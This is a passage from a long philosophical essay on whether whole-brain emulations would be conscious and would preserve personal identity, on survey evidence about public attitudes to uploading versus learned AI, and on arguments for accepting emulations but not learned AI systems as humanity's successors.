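Each neuron in a brain acts directly on many others, whereas a computer stores the state of a modelled neuron as a number in memory, which a processor fetches, updates and writes back. The chips have the same wiring whether they run a brain model or payroll software. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that, under integrated information theory (IIT), the computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch had already written in *Consciousness* (2014) that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

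In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied integrated information theory (IIT) to small systems of on-off units. They had a basic stored-program computer simulate another system so that the two were functionally equivalent. According to IIT, the two still differed in experience, whatever the simulated system did. They infer that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience. This counts against conscious emulations only if IIT is true.

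*What we are is more than what we do* allows that, under IIT, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. In Chalmers's thought experiment, the woman's neurons can be replaced by circuits in their old positions or by processes in a distant computer linked by radio. She could therefore remain conscious under IIT if the circuits were suitable. With the radio link, she would lose her experience while insisting that she hadn't, an outcome that (5) treats as implausible.

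In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) reject IIT for a related reason. They think a theory of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept and talk about it. An emulation would talk about its experiences as readily as the original person, through a model of the same neural events. If it felt nothing, we could explain everything it said about feelings without mentioning any, and we might wonder whether the same is true of us. A defender of IIT can answer that our talk comes from a conscious physical structure and the emulation reproduces only the effects.

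Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept more of IIT than Bostrom and Shulman do. They agree with IIT that the organisation behind consciousness must belong to the system itself rather than to an observer's description of it, and that matching behaviour isn't enough. An enormous table listing what a person would do after every possible history would match her behaviour perfectly, but it would have no internal state corresponding to, say, a particular memory, so no one could alter that state and observe the effects. Kanai and Ma exclude the table, as well as a film of a brain and a static connectome file. To qualify, a system must have counterparts of the brain's relevant internal states that respond to interference as the originals would. By definition, an emulation is meant to meet much the same condition.

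Kanai and Ma disagree with integrated information theory (IIT) about where to look for a system's organisation. IIT's supporters take the computer's hardware elements as the units, but some combination of hardware states might capture the system's own organisation better. IIT also holds that a system is conscious only at the scale where integration is greatest, while Kanai and Ma leave open that it could be conscious at several scales.

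Their central result is conditional: if experience depends on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same experience. They add a version for imperfect copies. Suppose that the brain and the emulation differ in organisation by less than ε, and that a given difference in organisation never produces more than *L* times as much difference in experience. Then

difference in experience < *L* × ε

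Nobody can yet measure either quantity, and Kanai and Ma admit that they have no rule for choosing the right scale. They also don't claim that present computers have the required organisation. But they do show that calling an emulation a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with two examples. A simulated hurricane doesn't make the computer wet, but a simulated calculator that adds 2 and 2 does produce 4. Anyone who cites the hurricane to argue that an emulation wouldn't be conscious is assuming that consciousness differs from calculation in this respect.

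### Consciousness and living cells

*Biological naturalism*, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He doesn't insist on carbon, since life might have another chemistry. He doubts that software could be conscious because a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. A neuron has to send signals and keep itself alive, and the two jobs overlap. Some neurons' spikes appear to stop damaging oxygen compounds from building up in the cell. Nitric oxide, a chemical that carries signals, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon neurons would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of points.

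Seth draws on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao to argue that silicon replacements would inevitably change how the brain worked and how the person behaved. If so, (1) is false, and nobody needs to explain how experience could fade unnoticed.

This objection is stronger against replacing neurons in a living brain than against a complete emulation, because modellers can include nitric oxide and metabolism in an emulation. That would take far more computing power than modelling simple neurons, and Seth notes that digital approximations of continuous processes are generally not exact. But brains are also noisy, and Kanai and Ma argue that a copy need only match the brain at the level of detail that matters for consciousness, since otherwise no two physical systems would ever count as the same. If Seth is right about how closely signalling and metabolism are joined, an emulation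 made of simple neurons would probably behave wrongly, which researchers could detect by testing it.

Seth also argues from energy use. A program runs identically on different machines only because the machines keep correcting errors, which takes energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably can't work this way, so whatever they compute may be inseparable from their tissue. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain runs portable software, but an emulation only needs a computer that can calculate what the tissue would have done.

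Even a perfect model of metabolism does not metabolise. Seth counts digestion and blood circulation among the functions that necessarily involve particular materials. If consciousness is like digestion in this respect, adding detail to a brain model won't produce it. Kanai and Ma reply that biological naturalists have to say what the living material contributes. An emulation could be conscious if another medium could play the same causal role, but not otherwise. Seth says his criticisms challenge the assumption that consciousness in silicon must be possible, but don't prove it impossible.

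### Caplan and Hanson on neutrality

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* sets aside whether ems would be conscious and examines what sort of society they would form. His colleague Bryan Caplan, reviewing it on Econlib in June 2016, wrote that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Caplan argued that the book tacitly assumes ems are just as human as we are, and cited as evidence how little it covers the lives of biological humans. He also objected that Hanson calls ems the reader's "descendants", a word that Caplan thought he and almost everyone else would use for biological humans.

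Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said that a book applying social science to ems needs ordinary words such as "people", and would be unreadable if he replaced each one with a phrase disclaiming any philosophical view. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short.

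Caplan found this bizarre. In a rejoinder, also on Econlib, he noted that by Hanson's account biological humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would happen to religion. He argued that losing interest in humans once trillions of ems exist makes sense only if the ems are literally conscious.

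Caplan then asked Hanson to rate some possible futures, and published the answers on Econlib. Hanson first stressed that his values should have no bearing on the quality of his book. With 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best, he gave these ratings:

| Future | Hanson's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the em era | 5 |
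| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. In the comments, Hanson objected that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the future as a whole has huge value. He called it "bizarrely numerological" to think that only creatures made of many atoms with eight protons (oxygen) are conscious or have moral value. The following month, Caplan (2016) wrote that he doesn't think ems would really be conscious, so even enslaved ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder.

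Hanson is right that most of his forecasts don't depend on the answer. Unconscious ems that behaved exactly like conscious ones would take the same jobs and crowd into the same cities. But the word "descendants" suggests whose lives the reader should care about, and his ratings show that he values an em future. Caplan gave no account in these posts of what a faithful copy would lack. One of his readers asked which component of a human mind the engineers would have to leave out. Caplan didn't give the answer a biological naturalist could give, which is that they would have left out the living cells.

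### One person, one copy, two copies

Even if an emulation is conscious, it might not be the person whose brain was scanned. Chalmers's twin example shows that two beings can have the same organisation and the same experiences without being the same person, so the replacement argument can't by itself settle whether the emulation is the original person.

Chalmers first imagines a scanner that leaves the brain intact, which nobody yet knows how to build. After Dave is scanned, there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy who may have rights of his own.

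Now suppose the scanner destroys the brain, as real methods do. DigiDave is exactly as he was in the first case. If he wasn't Dave then, it is hard to see how destroying a brain somewhere else could make him Dave now. On this reasoning, Dave has died and left a copy.

Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. If the person after each operation is the same as the person before it, then

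Dave = Dave₁ = Dave₂ = … = Dave₁₀₀

and Dave survives with a wholly artificial brain. Anyone who denies this must say that some operation killed him, or that he died by degrees, and the operations could be as small as a single neuron. The surgeons could also work faster, over hours, then minutes, then seconds. Replacing everything at once is the limiting case, and it looks very much like destructive scanning.

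The two arguments can't both be sound. One way to resolve the conflict is the *closest-continuer* theory, on which Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. This is BioDave if the brain remains and DigiDave if it doesn't. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else. A pessimist can instead say that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one arguably remains the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch does not. Chalmers leans towards thinking that Dave survives destructive scanning, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, 38 per cent leaned towards survival in the similar case of teletransportation and 31 per cent towards death.

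The puzzle is harder if technicians destroy the brain and start two emulations from the same scan. Neither has a better claim to be Dave. They can't both be identical to him, because they would then be identical to each other, and within hours they may hold different opinions. Yet if running only one emulation would have saved Dave's life, it's odd to say that running a second one killed him.

Derek Parfit argues that survival in the strict sense may not be what matters. In a 1984 discussion that Chalmers applies to uploading, Parfit considers a person whose two brain hemispheres end up in separate bodies. The original person is identical to neither of the resulting people but stands in a special relation to both, and Parfit claims that this relation, rather than identity, is what matters. On this view, two emulations of Dave would each preserve what matters, and there would be no deeper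 fact about which was really him.

| Case | Survival requires the living brain | Closest-continuer theory | Parfit's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan leaves the brain intact | Dave survives in his old body | Dave survives in his old body | what matters continues in both |
| Scan destroys the brain, one emulation | Dave dies | Dave survives as the emulation | what matters continues |
| Scan destroys the brain, two emulations | Dave dies | no single closest continuer | what matters continues in both |
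| Gradual replacement | Dave dies at some point | Dave survives | what matters continues |

The last two columns assume that the emulations are conscious. Chalmers thinks that Parfit's approach gives optimists their best reply, but it leaves practical problems, such as who legally owns the house if Dave survives as two beings. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might share rights and responsibilities, as the earlier and later stages of one person do now.

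Emulations would face the same puzzle whenever they changed computers. To transfer one, the operators copy its data, start the copy and delete the original. Bostrom and Shulman think this "teleportation" can satisfy an emulation's interest in survival, and that emulation itself can amount to survival for a human, much like waking from a coma. If Parfit is right, a transfer preserves what matters as well as a night's sleep does. If survival requires the same hardware to keep running, every transfer kills someone and creates a replacement with the same memories. If the operators do not delete the original, there are two conscious beings. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one.

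### Descendants do not have to be survivors

A person could be sure that destructive scanning kills whoever is scanned and still regard the resulting emulations as humanity's descendants, because children are not the same people as their parents either. Survival would still matter when that person decided whether to be scanned. They would have reason to refuse a scan while healthy, but might accept one after death if their brain could be preserved well enough.

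If emulation preserves people, some of those running the world would be the same people as before, not just their descendants. But this would apply only to people who had been scanned, and Hanson expects the emulation economy to be built from copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. Nearly everyone else would be handing the world to copies of strangers, and would not have their own survival as a reason to welcome it.

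Consciousness is harder to set aside, because parents care how life goes for their children, and an unconscious successor would have no experiences for anyone to care about. If IIT or biological naturalism is right, the successor that thinks most like us could grieve, joke and argue about its own consciousness exactly as we do without feeling anything. A world run by such emulations would be the kind of society without conscious beings that Bostrom has warned about. People who think descendants must be conscious would then have to reject claim (3) of the argument from cognitive continuity, that nothing else counts against a faithful emulation.

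The objections to conscious emulations from integrated information theory (IIT) and biological naturalism also apply to today's learned AI systems. IIT's objection covers ordinary computers whatever program they run, and biological naturalism excludes anything that isn't alive. Both theories separate experience from humanlike thought, so an artificial organism with a very strange mind might be conscious even if a perfect emulation of a person was not.

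Even if functionalism is right and emulations are conscious, it remains an open question whether learned systems are. The gradual-replacement argument starts with a brain that we already know to be conscious and preserves its organisation. A language model doesn't start from a conscious brain, and its organisation is very different. Bostrom and Shulman think that some AIs quite unlike brains could be conscious, but say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term systems are conscious to any degree. Chalmers thinks uploads almost certainly can be conscious if functionalism is correct, but *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 he argued for only about 25 per cent confidence in conscious AI within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious.

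*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that language models are not conscious, because consciousness requires continual learning and they don't learn continually. If so, an emulation that couldn't learn wouldn't be conscious either, however closely it resembled the person at the moment of the scan.

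## Whether people favour emulations over learned AI

Discussions of artificial successors often assume that people who would accept emulations would reject learned AI systems. Panickssery is a clear example, but one writer can't show how common the combination is. Researchers have surveyed people about emulations several times. To interpret the results, it helps to keep four judgements apart:

- that an emulation would be conscious;
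- that it would deserve moral concern;
- that the scanned person would survive as the emulation;
- that emulations may take over from biological humans.

A person can accept some of these and not others. Most people believe that dogs are conscious and that hurting them is wrong, but would not want dogs to run the world. The common assumption is about who may take over, so answers about consciousness, concern or survival bear on it only indirectly.

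### Moral concern for copied brains

The best figures on moral concern come from the Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys representative samples of US adults about AI. In the first wave of its survey, in late 2021, 1,232 people rated their moral concern for several types of AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report an average of 3.33 for "exact digital copies of human brains" and 2.46 for AI video game characters.

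*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) offers a better comparison than the one with game characters, which emulations can easily outscore. It covers the 2021 wave and two more from 2023, with 3,500 respondents in all. On a scale from 1 to 5, copies of human brains averaged 3.43 and "complex language algorithms" averaged 2.90. This is the clearest survey evidence that the public puts emulations ahead of learned AI in any respect.

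The gap may largely reflect beliefs about consciousness. In 2021 respondents rated existing AI systems much higher for analytical thinking than for having feelings, and they may have expected an exact copy of a brain to feel what a brain feels. When researchers asked in 2023 about a language model that had developed the capacity to suffer, 68 per cent agreed that people must not cause it unnecessary suffering. Someone who gives a brain copy more concern because they expect it to have feelings isn't favouring it for thinking like a human, and might lose the preference if they came to believe that language models have feelings too.

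*2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment that varied 11 features of imagined AIs to see which made people give them more moral consideration. A physical body and prosocial behaviour, such as helping others, had the largest effects. People might therefore give more moral consideration to a friendly robot controlled by a language model than to a bodiless emulation of an unpleasant person.

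People also don't seem to judge a mind's closeness to humanity by whether it was once biological. The 2021 respondents saw AI personal assistants as more socially connected to humans (3.74) than exact digital copies of animals (3.08), although a copied animal brain would have far more in common with ours.

### Opposition to uploading

People can be concerned for emulations without wanting anyone to make them. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplementary survey of 1,099 US adults that the Sentience Institute ran between May and July 2023. The survey included two questions on uploading. One gave the case for it (longer lives, using fewer resources, greater intelligence) and the case against it (that uploaded people would no longer be truly human), then asked respondents to place themselves on a scale between the two. The other asked whether they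 supported "humans using advanced technology in the future to upload their minds into computers".

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an article on the results, gives these figures:

| Position | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Support a global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| Support a global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 70% |
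| Support a ban on general AI smarter than humans | 63% |
| Oppose uploading human minds to computers | 59% |

Uploading looks slightly less unpopular than superhuman AI, but the comparison is weak. People can oppose a practice without wanting to ban it, so support for banning uploading would probably have been lower than the 59 per cent who opposed it. On the other hand, the ban percentages leave out respondents who had no opinion. The four-point difference is also little more than the sampling error of about three points on each figure.

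The survey also didn't cleanly separate emulations from other AI, because the researchers told respondents that "robots/AIs" included "virtual copies of human brains". The ban on sentience that 70 per cent supported would therefore literally cover conscious emulations, though probably few respondents had them in mind.

People objected to enhanced humans and hybrids at least as much as to sentient AI, so they do not seem simply to prefer whatever is closer to human. The gap was wider in 2021, when 58 per cent supported banning sentience in AIs, 63 per cent AI-enhanced humans and 65 per cent hybrids. The researchers did not define "AI-enhanced" or "hybrid", so some respondents may have imagined cyborgs from films. Even so, the answers suggest that many people find an altered human at least as disturbing as a new kind of machine.

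Psychologists in Finland have looked more closely at who approves of uploading. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave 1,007 native English speakers a story about a scientist who injects himself with microscopic robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one, much as in Chalmers's thought experiment, and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way" from 1 to 7.

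| Belief about an afterlife | Participants | Average approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 |

The average over all participants works out at about 4.2, just above the midpoint. This is more favourable than the American survey's result, probably partly because about two thirds of the participants were atheists or agnostics, and partly because they were judging one man's decision about his own brain, which people might tolerate without wanting uploading to become common. The scientist in the story also wakes up, which removes two of the usual doubts by suggesting that he is conscious and has survived. The researchers had his body die in the story so that participants would not have to think about two copies of one mind.

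People who felt strongly that their own lives mattered tended to approve less, although the correlation was weak (−0.19). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, an earlier paper by the same group (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues), reported four studies with 952 participants. People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more, as did older people. People familiar with science fiction and those who feared death were more favourable. Laakasuo told PsyPost, for *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but could not explain it.

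None of these studies asked participants to compare an emulation with a learned AI system, but they suggest why some people might prefer the learned system. Training a language model doesn't require taking apart a person's brain, so people who object to uploading because they find it disgusting or think it interferes with the soul may not have the same objection to a language model.

### Survival and machine consciousness

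Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. One, as worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Just over half of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, and just over a quarter towards survival. A philosopher who chose "death" might still expect the emulation to be conscious, to deserve rights and to be a worthy member of the next generation, so the result doesn't show that half of philosophers would reject emulations as successors.

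*What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post on the survey results, reports that philosophers who think people survive uploading were somewhat more likely to say that future AI systems will be conscious. They were also more likely to say that there is understanding in the Chinese Room, John Searle's imaginary room in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. The correlations were weak, but they suggest that accepting emulations does not usually go with rejecting learned AI. They also make sense, because a functionalist has a reason to think that software can be conscious whether engineers copied it from a brain or trained it.

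Laakasuo and colleagues also found that people more familiar with science fiction were more approving of uploading, and in the 2023 American survey, self-identified science fiction fans were more willing to protect sentient AIs with a bill of rights. The two studies sampled different people, so we can't tell from them how many held both views. Still, some people seem to be more open to artificial minds, whatever their origin.

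Belief in survival is probably much more common among people who hope to be preserved. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be in 200 years, after destructive uploading, as about themselves today. Cryonics means freezing bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later, so a survey about it is likely to attract people who already take uploading seriously. The result baffled the survey's author, who wondered whether respondents would really treat a 1 per cent risk to that distant person like the same risk to themselves now.

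### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys asked whether emulations, or any other artificial minds, should succeed humanity. In the closest question in the 2021 AIMS survey, 80 per cent of respondents agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. That is strong evidence against public support for handing power to AIs in general, but the question didn't distinguish emulations from learned systems. The 2023 supplement asked which universe would be better and included one without humans among the answers, but didn't specify who or what would live there instead.

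More recent work still focuses on minds and moral status. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports another AIMS wave and a supplement in 2025, and a study of how people perceive the minds and morality of 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. Views of learned systems may have changed considerably since 2023, because people now have much more experience talking to them.

To test properly whether people favour emulations over learned AI, researchers would have to describe two futures that differ only in which of the two is in charge. Biological humans would have to be equally safe and prosperous in both, and researchers would have to tell respondents whether the successors were conscious. Otherwise someone might prefer emulations only because they seemed safer, or learned AI only because it seemed easier to switch off.

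### Hanson's audiences

The closest thing to evidence on succession comes from Hanson's talks about his book *The Age of Em*, and it contradicts the common assumption that people would favour emulations. After about sixty talks, he wrote that listeners often compared his scenario with one in which other kinds of software took most jobs first, and that most who made the comparison preferred the other software.

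The preference puzzled Hanson because biological humans would fare much the same in either case. They would lose their jobs, machines would manage a world too fast and complicated for them, and whether they went hungry would depend mainly on how well they had insured themselves and shared their wealth. Some listeners said they worried that ems would have worse lives than people today. Hanson thought this hard to defend, because anyone who holds that em lives wouldn't be worth living must either show that they would be much worse than most human lives in history or accept that most of those weren't worth living either.

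Mostly, though, he heard complaints about humans losing status. People can vividly imagine ems beating them at the contests humans use to rank one another, then laughing at them. A sufficiently alien machine might do the same work without people comparing themselves to it. On this explanation, people find emulations unwelcome because they resent being surpassed by someone so like themselves.

This is one speaker's impression of his audiences, and he gives no counts. The people who raised the comparison weren't a random sample even of those in the room. They had also just heard a detailed account of an economy run by ems, with all its unattractive features, while they mostly had to imagine the alternative. They might have preferred ems after a talk that described a world run by learned AI in equal detail.

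The status explanation is plausible but untested. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* similarly suggests that people may oppose sentient AI and hybrids because these threaten what they see as distinctively human, though it also mentions a preference for keeping things as they are. If Hanson is right, the advantage he noticed for learned AI should have shrunk since his talks. Language models now argue, joke and beat people at tests designed for humans, so they invite many of the comparisons he expected only with ems.

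Some of his listeners may instead have preferred learned AI because they cared about ems. If ems can suffer and other software can't, it is better to give the drudgery to the other software. This would reconcile Hanson's report with the AIMS results, because caring more about a copied brain than about a language algorithm can be a reason to oppose creating billions of copied brains and putting them to work.

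Hanson adds that biological people's reluctance to see themselves in emulations could cause trouble early in the transition, when biological people's opinions will matter more than they will later. If his impression of his audiences is right, emulations might meet strong resistance when they most need acceptance.

### Writers on the long-term future

A preference for emulations is easier to find among people who write about the long-term future, who hold it for several different reasons. Panickssery accepts emulated descendants of her own family but not an AI chosen for its merits. Koene cares about patterns of mind, which gives him a reason to welcome emulations but doesn't commit him to rejecting everything else.

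Hanson would like emulations to come first because he thinks more of our minds and habits would then last longer. But he isn't an example of the supposed pattern either, since he also counts learned AI systems as humanity's offspring. Nick Bostrom's reason was safety. In a passage Hanson quotes from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that on balance an AI transition would be less risky if emulation came before it, though Hanson reads him as unable to finally rank the two. Someone can want emulations first as a precaution without regarding them as descendants.

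Dearnaley, by contrast, would rather trust a learned AI that wanted only what was good for people than an upload with ordinary human ambitions. So even in this small circle, where most people have thought about uploading for years, those sympathetic to emulations aren't reliably hostile to learned AI.

Some writers have argued for accepting emulations while rejecting learned AI, but there is no good evidence that this view is common outside their circle. Americans do show more moral concern for copied brains than for language algorithms. But in 2023 most of those surveyed opposed uploading and most wanted to ban AI smarter than humans, so many would presumably prefer neither kind of successor.

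## Reasons for accepting emulations and rejecting learned AI

The view that emulations could be our descendants and learned AI systems could not may be uncommon, but it could still be right. Someone defending it can give five reasons for treating an emulation differently:

- It starts with human values, which nobody has to specify or train in.
- There is better evidence that it would be conscious.
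- It comes from a particular person.
- We can understand and predict it by putting ourselves in its place.
- It is one of us, and loyalty to one's own kind is legitimate.

A faithful emulation seems to have all these advantages at once, so it's hard to tell how much each one matters. It helps to imagine successors that have some and lack others:

- a learned system that researchers have verified to have human values;
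- an emulation of someone whom nobody can identify;
- a learned system whose training has given it a humanlike organisation of thought;
- a learned system that is certainly conscious but thinks in a thoroughly alien way.

Some of the reasons depend on how little we know about learned systems, so they only justify caution for now. Others would favour emulations however much we knew.

### Values that come with the brain

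The argument from values has three premises:

1. Whoever runs the world should have human values.
2. Nobody can write those values down in full, or confirm that training has instilled them in a machine.
3. A faithful emulation already has them, because the scan copies them along with everything else.

If these are true, an emulation is a safer successor than a learned system. Schons took up brain emulation mainly to limit the dangers of AI. He thought AI models might act more in line with our values if researchers could give them human thought and behaviour directly. He writes in his Asimov Press essay that the speed of AI development has made him less certain.

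The argument uses "human values" both for what one human wants and for concern about everyone, and these can differ, as the example of Stalin's emulation showed. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley remarks that wanting what is good for someone else is unusual enough to need a special word, "love", and that even very good parents aren't completely selfless. Dearnaley thinks that only a well-aligned AI, meaning one that wants what people want, could make uploading safe. The *alignment* problem would therefore have to be solved before uploading, whereas some people hope that uploading will solve it.

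The argument can work even if emulations are morally imperfect. People have long experience judging one another's character, and they could choose to scan a woman who has behaved decently for decades. No learned system has a comparable record. But she behaved decently among equals who could have punished her, which is weak evidence of how her emulation would behave with far more power than anyone else.

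If researchers could verify that a learned system cared about people as much as a particular person does, the argument from values would give them no reason to prefer an emulation of that person. On this argument, the learned system might even be preferable, because it needn't have any interests of its own. The argument therefore depends on our present uncertainty about learned systems' values, unless something will always prevent those systems from having the right ones.

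### Upload necessity

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 LessWrong post, conjectures that emulation is essentially the only way to get a more intelligent being on the side of a less intelligent one. In its example, a person runs a faster emulation of herself, and both go on caring about her family and her projects. The writer calls his position uploadism. It combines claims that emulation is sufficient for alignment with claims that it is necessary.

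| Claim | What it asserts | The writer's view of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | confident |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation and its original can be almost perfectly aligned | roughly true of some people, not all |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person except around an emulation of her | has seen no convincing alternative |
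| Strong upload necessity | A perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation is impossible | reasonably plausible |

He illustrates weak necessity with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI works out what a person wants by observing her. The AI can ignore some of her behaviour, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing. But as it takes on more kinds of task, it has to predict her preferences about more things, and he thinks its model of her would eventually have to be a full emulation. Training an aligned AI would then be a slow way of uploading someone, which explains the post's title.

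The case for strong necessity depends on what values are like. In the comments, the writer suggests that a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, so nobody could work out exactly what she would want without running that mind. Many values also refer to the person who holds them. For example, the writer wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving maths problems himself, and wouldn't be satisfied if something else solved them.

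He acknowledges that he knows of no rigorous proof for or against these claims. Parents and friends seem to be counterexamples, since they look after their children and one another without running emulations of them. He replies that parents partly create agreement with their children by shaping what the children want, and that close friends do simulate each other in some detail. But a friend's mental picture of you is nothing like a model of your neurons, so friendship suggests that people can care a good deal about someone they model only roughly.

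Perfect alignment may require much more than friendship does. The writer expects an emulation to drift from its original unless someone takes steps to prevent it, so an emulation is also unlikely to stay perfectly aligned for long. If the standard is instead the care that a good friend shows, a learned system might meet it without being an upload.

One commenter objected that there may be facts about how a person's vague preferences should be made precise, and that an AI could use those facts without emulating the person. The commenter added that an emulation might do worse, because many people lack the ability or inclination to work those facts out. The writer replied that some emulations would work them out, or could later build an AI that did.

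Even if upload necessity is true, it supports the argument from values less than one might expect. The writer doesn't believe in "human values" and wants only to align one agent with one person. Weak sufficiency is the claim that an emulation cares about its own original, which gives no assurance to people who haven't been scanned. They would live under emulations of strangers and depend on the strangers' goodwill.

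### Dangerous humans

Several commenters on the post doubted that this goodwill would be enough. One described a chief executive he had met as charming, good with people and apparently indifferent to what happened to them. He also mentioned distant ancestors who had left a place where they could worship freely because they wanted a community that allowed no disagreement. He thought an AI perfectly aligned with any such person would threaten humanity's existence.

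The writer replied that AI aligned with nobody is a much greater risk. He also wants to emulate more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

Suppose that 2 per cent of candidates are dangerous and that nobody can tell which. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one is

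1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each emulated person has an independent 2 per cent chance of being a would-be tyrant, the chance that a group includes at least one is 18 per cent for ten people and 87 per cent for a hundred. A single emulation is less likely to be dangerous, but nobody could restrain it if it were. A larger group has more people to oppose a tyrant, but it is safer only if they can stop him.

People today can usually restrain one another because no individual is a thousand times faster than the rest or can copy himself. Dearnaley thinks emulations with very different abilities could live together only under a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest of them. If he is right, a society of emulations would need the kind of trustworthy AI that, according to (2), nobody can confirm they have built.

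Emulations could also be the victims. Another commenter feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them undetected. He thought democracies stay stable partly because citizens could overthrow the government, which emulations on someone else's server could not do. The writer answered that nobody can predict such a world and that people would put enormous effort into planning once uploading became practical. That is probably true, but the writer's answer didn't include a plan.

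Choosing carefully whom to emulate first might help with both dangers. The writer suggested choosing people for their philosophical competence. A commenter replied that such people are disproportionately atheists, and that much of the public would therefore reject them as unrepresentative.

A reader of Dearnaley's essay proposed a harsher safeguard. Researchers with full access to an emulated brain could edit, monitor and control it until it was more trustworthy than an artificial neural network. The reader called this dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. However, editing would give up the advantage claimed in (3), because someone would have to specify which values the editing should produce, and emulation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

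### Evidence of consciousness

Functionalists can use the gradual-replacement argument to support the claim that an emulation would be conscious, but not that a learned system would be. So anyone who thinks our descendants must be conscious has better grounds for accepting an emulation, unless their theory of consciousness rules it out for both.

*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare*, another LessWrong post, accepts functionalism but uses emulations to argue for taking learned systems more seriously. An emulation would deserve moral concern even though it has no living cells, so the basis for that concern must be a feature of its computation. Researchers can then look for the same feature in language models.

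The post proposes that the structure of emotion is one such feature. Psychologists arrange human emotions along dimensions such as pleasant to unpleasant and calm to excited, and researchers have found similar arrangements inside language models. These arrangements seem to affect the models' behaviour. When researchers steered a model towards attributing outcomes to others instead of itself, its output shifted from guilt to anger.

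A model may need this structure to predict emotional writing, whether or not it feels anything. The post replies that human emotions exist because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and we feel them all the same. This shows that a structure's original purpose doesn't rule out feeling, but it doesn't make the structure good evidence of feeling. Suppose someone gives a language model a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, and expects to find the structure in 99 per cent of conscious models and 95 per cent of unconscious ones. After finding it, they should put the chance at

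(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.4 per cent

The numbers are invented, but any model that predicts human writing well would probably have developed the structure, so finding it can't change anyone's mind much.

The post also argues that a mind doesn't have to last long to matter. It would be wrong to torment a series of emulations that each existed for only a few minutes. This argument is convincing about cruelty but less relevant to succession, because a being that exists so briefly can't run the world.

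Better evidence may eventually show that some learned system is conscious. The argument from consciousness would then give no reason to reject that system, however alien its thought, and anyone who still rejected it would need a different reason.

### Origin in a particular person

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the view that people may keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something better. This attitude could explain why Panickssery accepts her own family's uploads but not a better AI. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) illustrates it with two examples. We might have good reason not to demolish the Great Pyramid even if we could build a finer one on the same spot. A family may keep a battered dining table because a much-loved relative built it, or because they remember the conversations they had around it.

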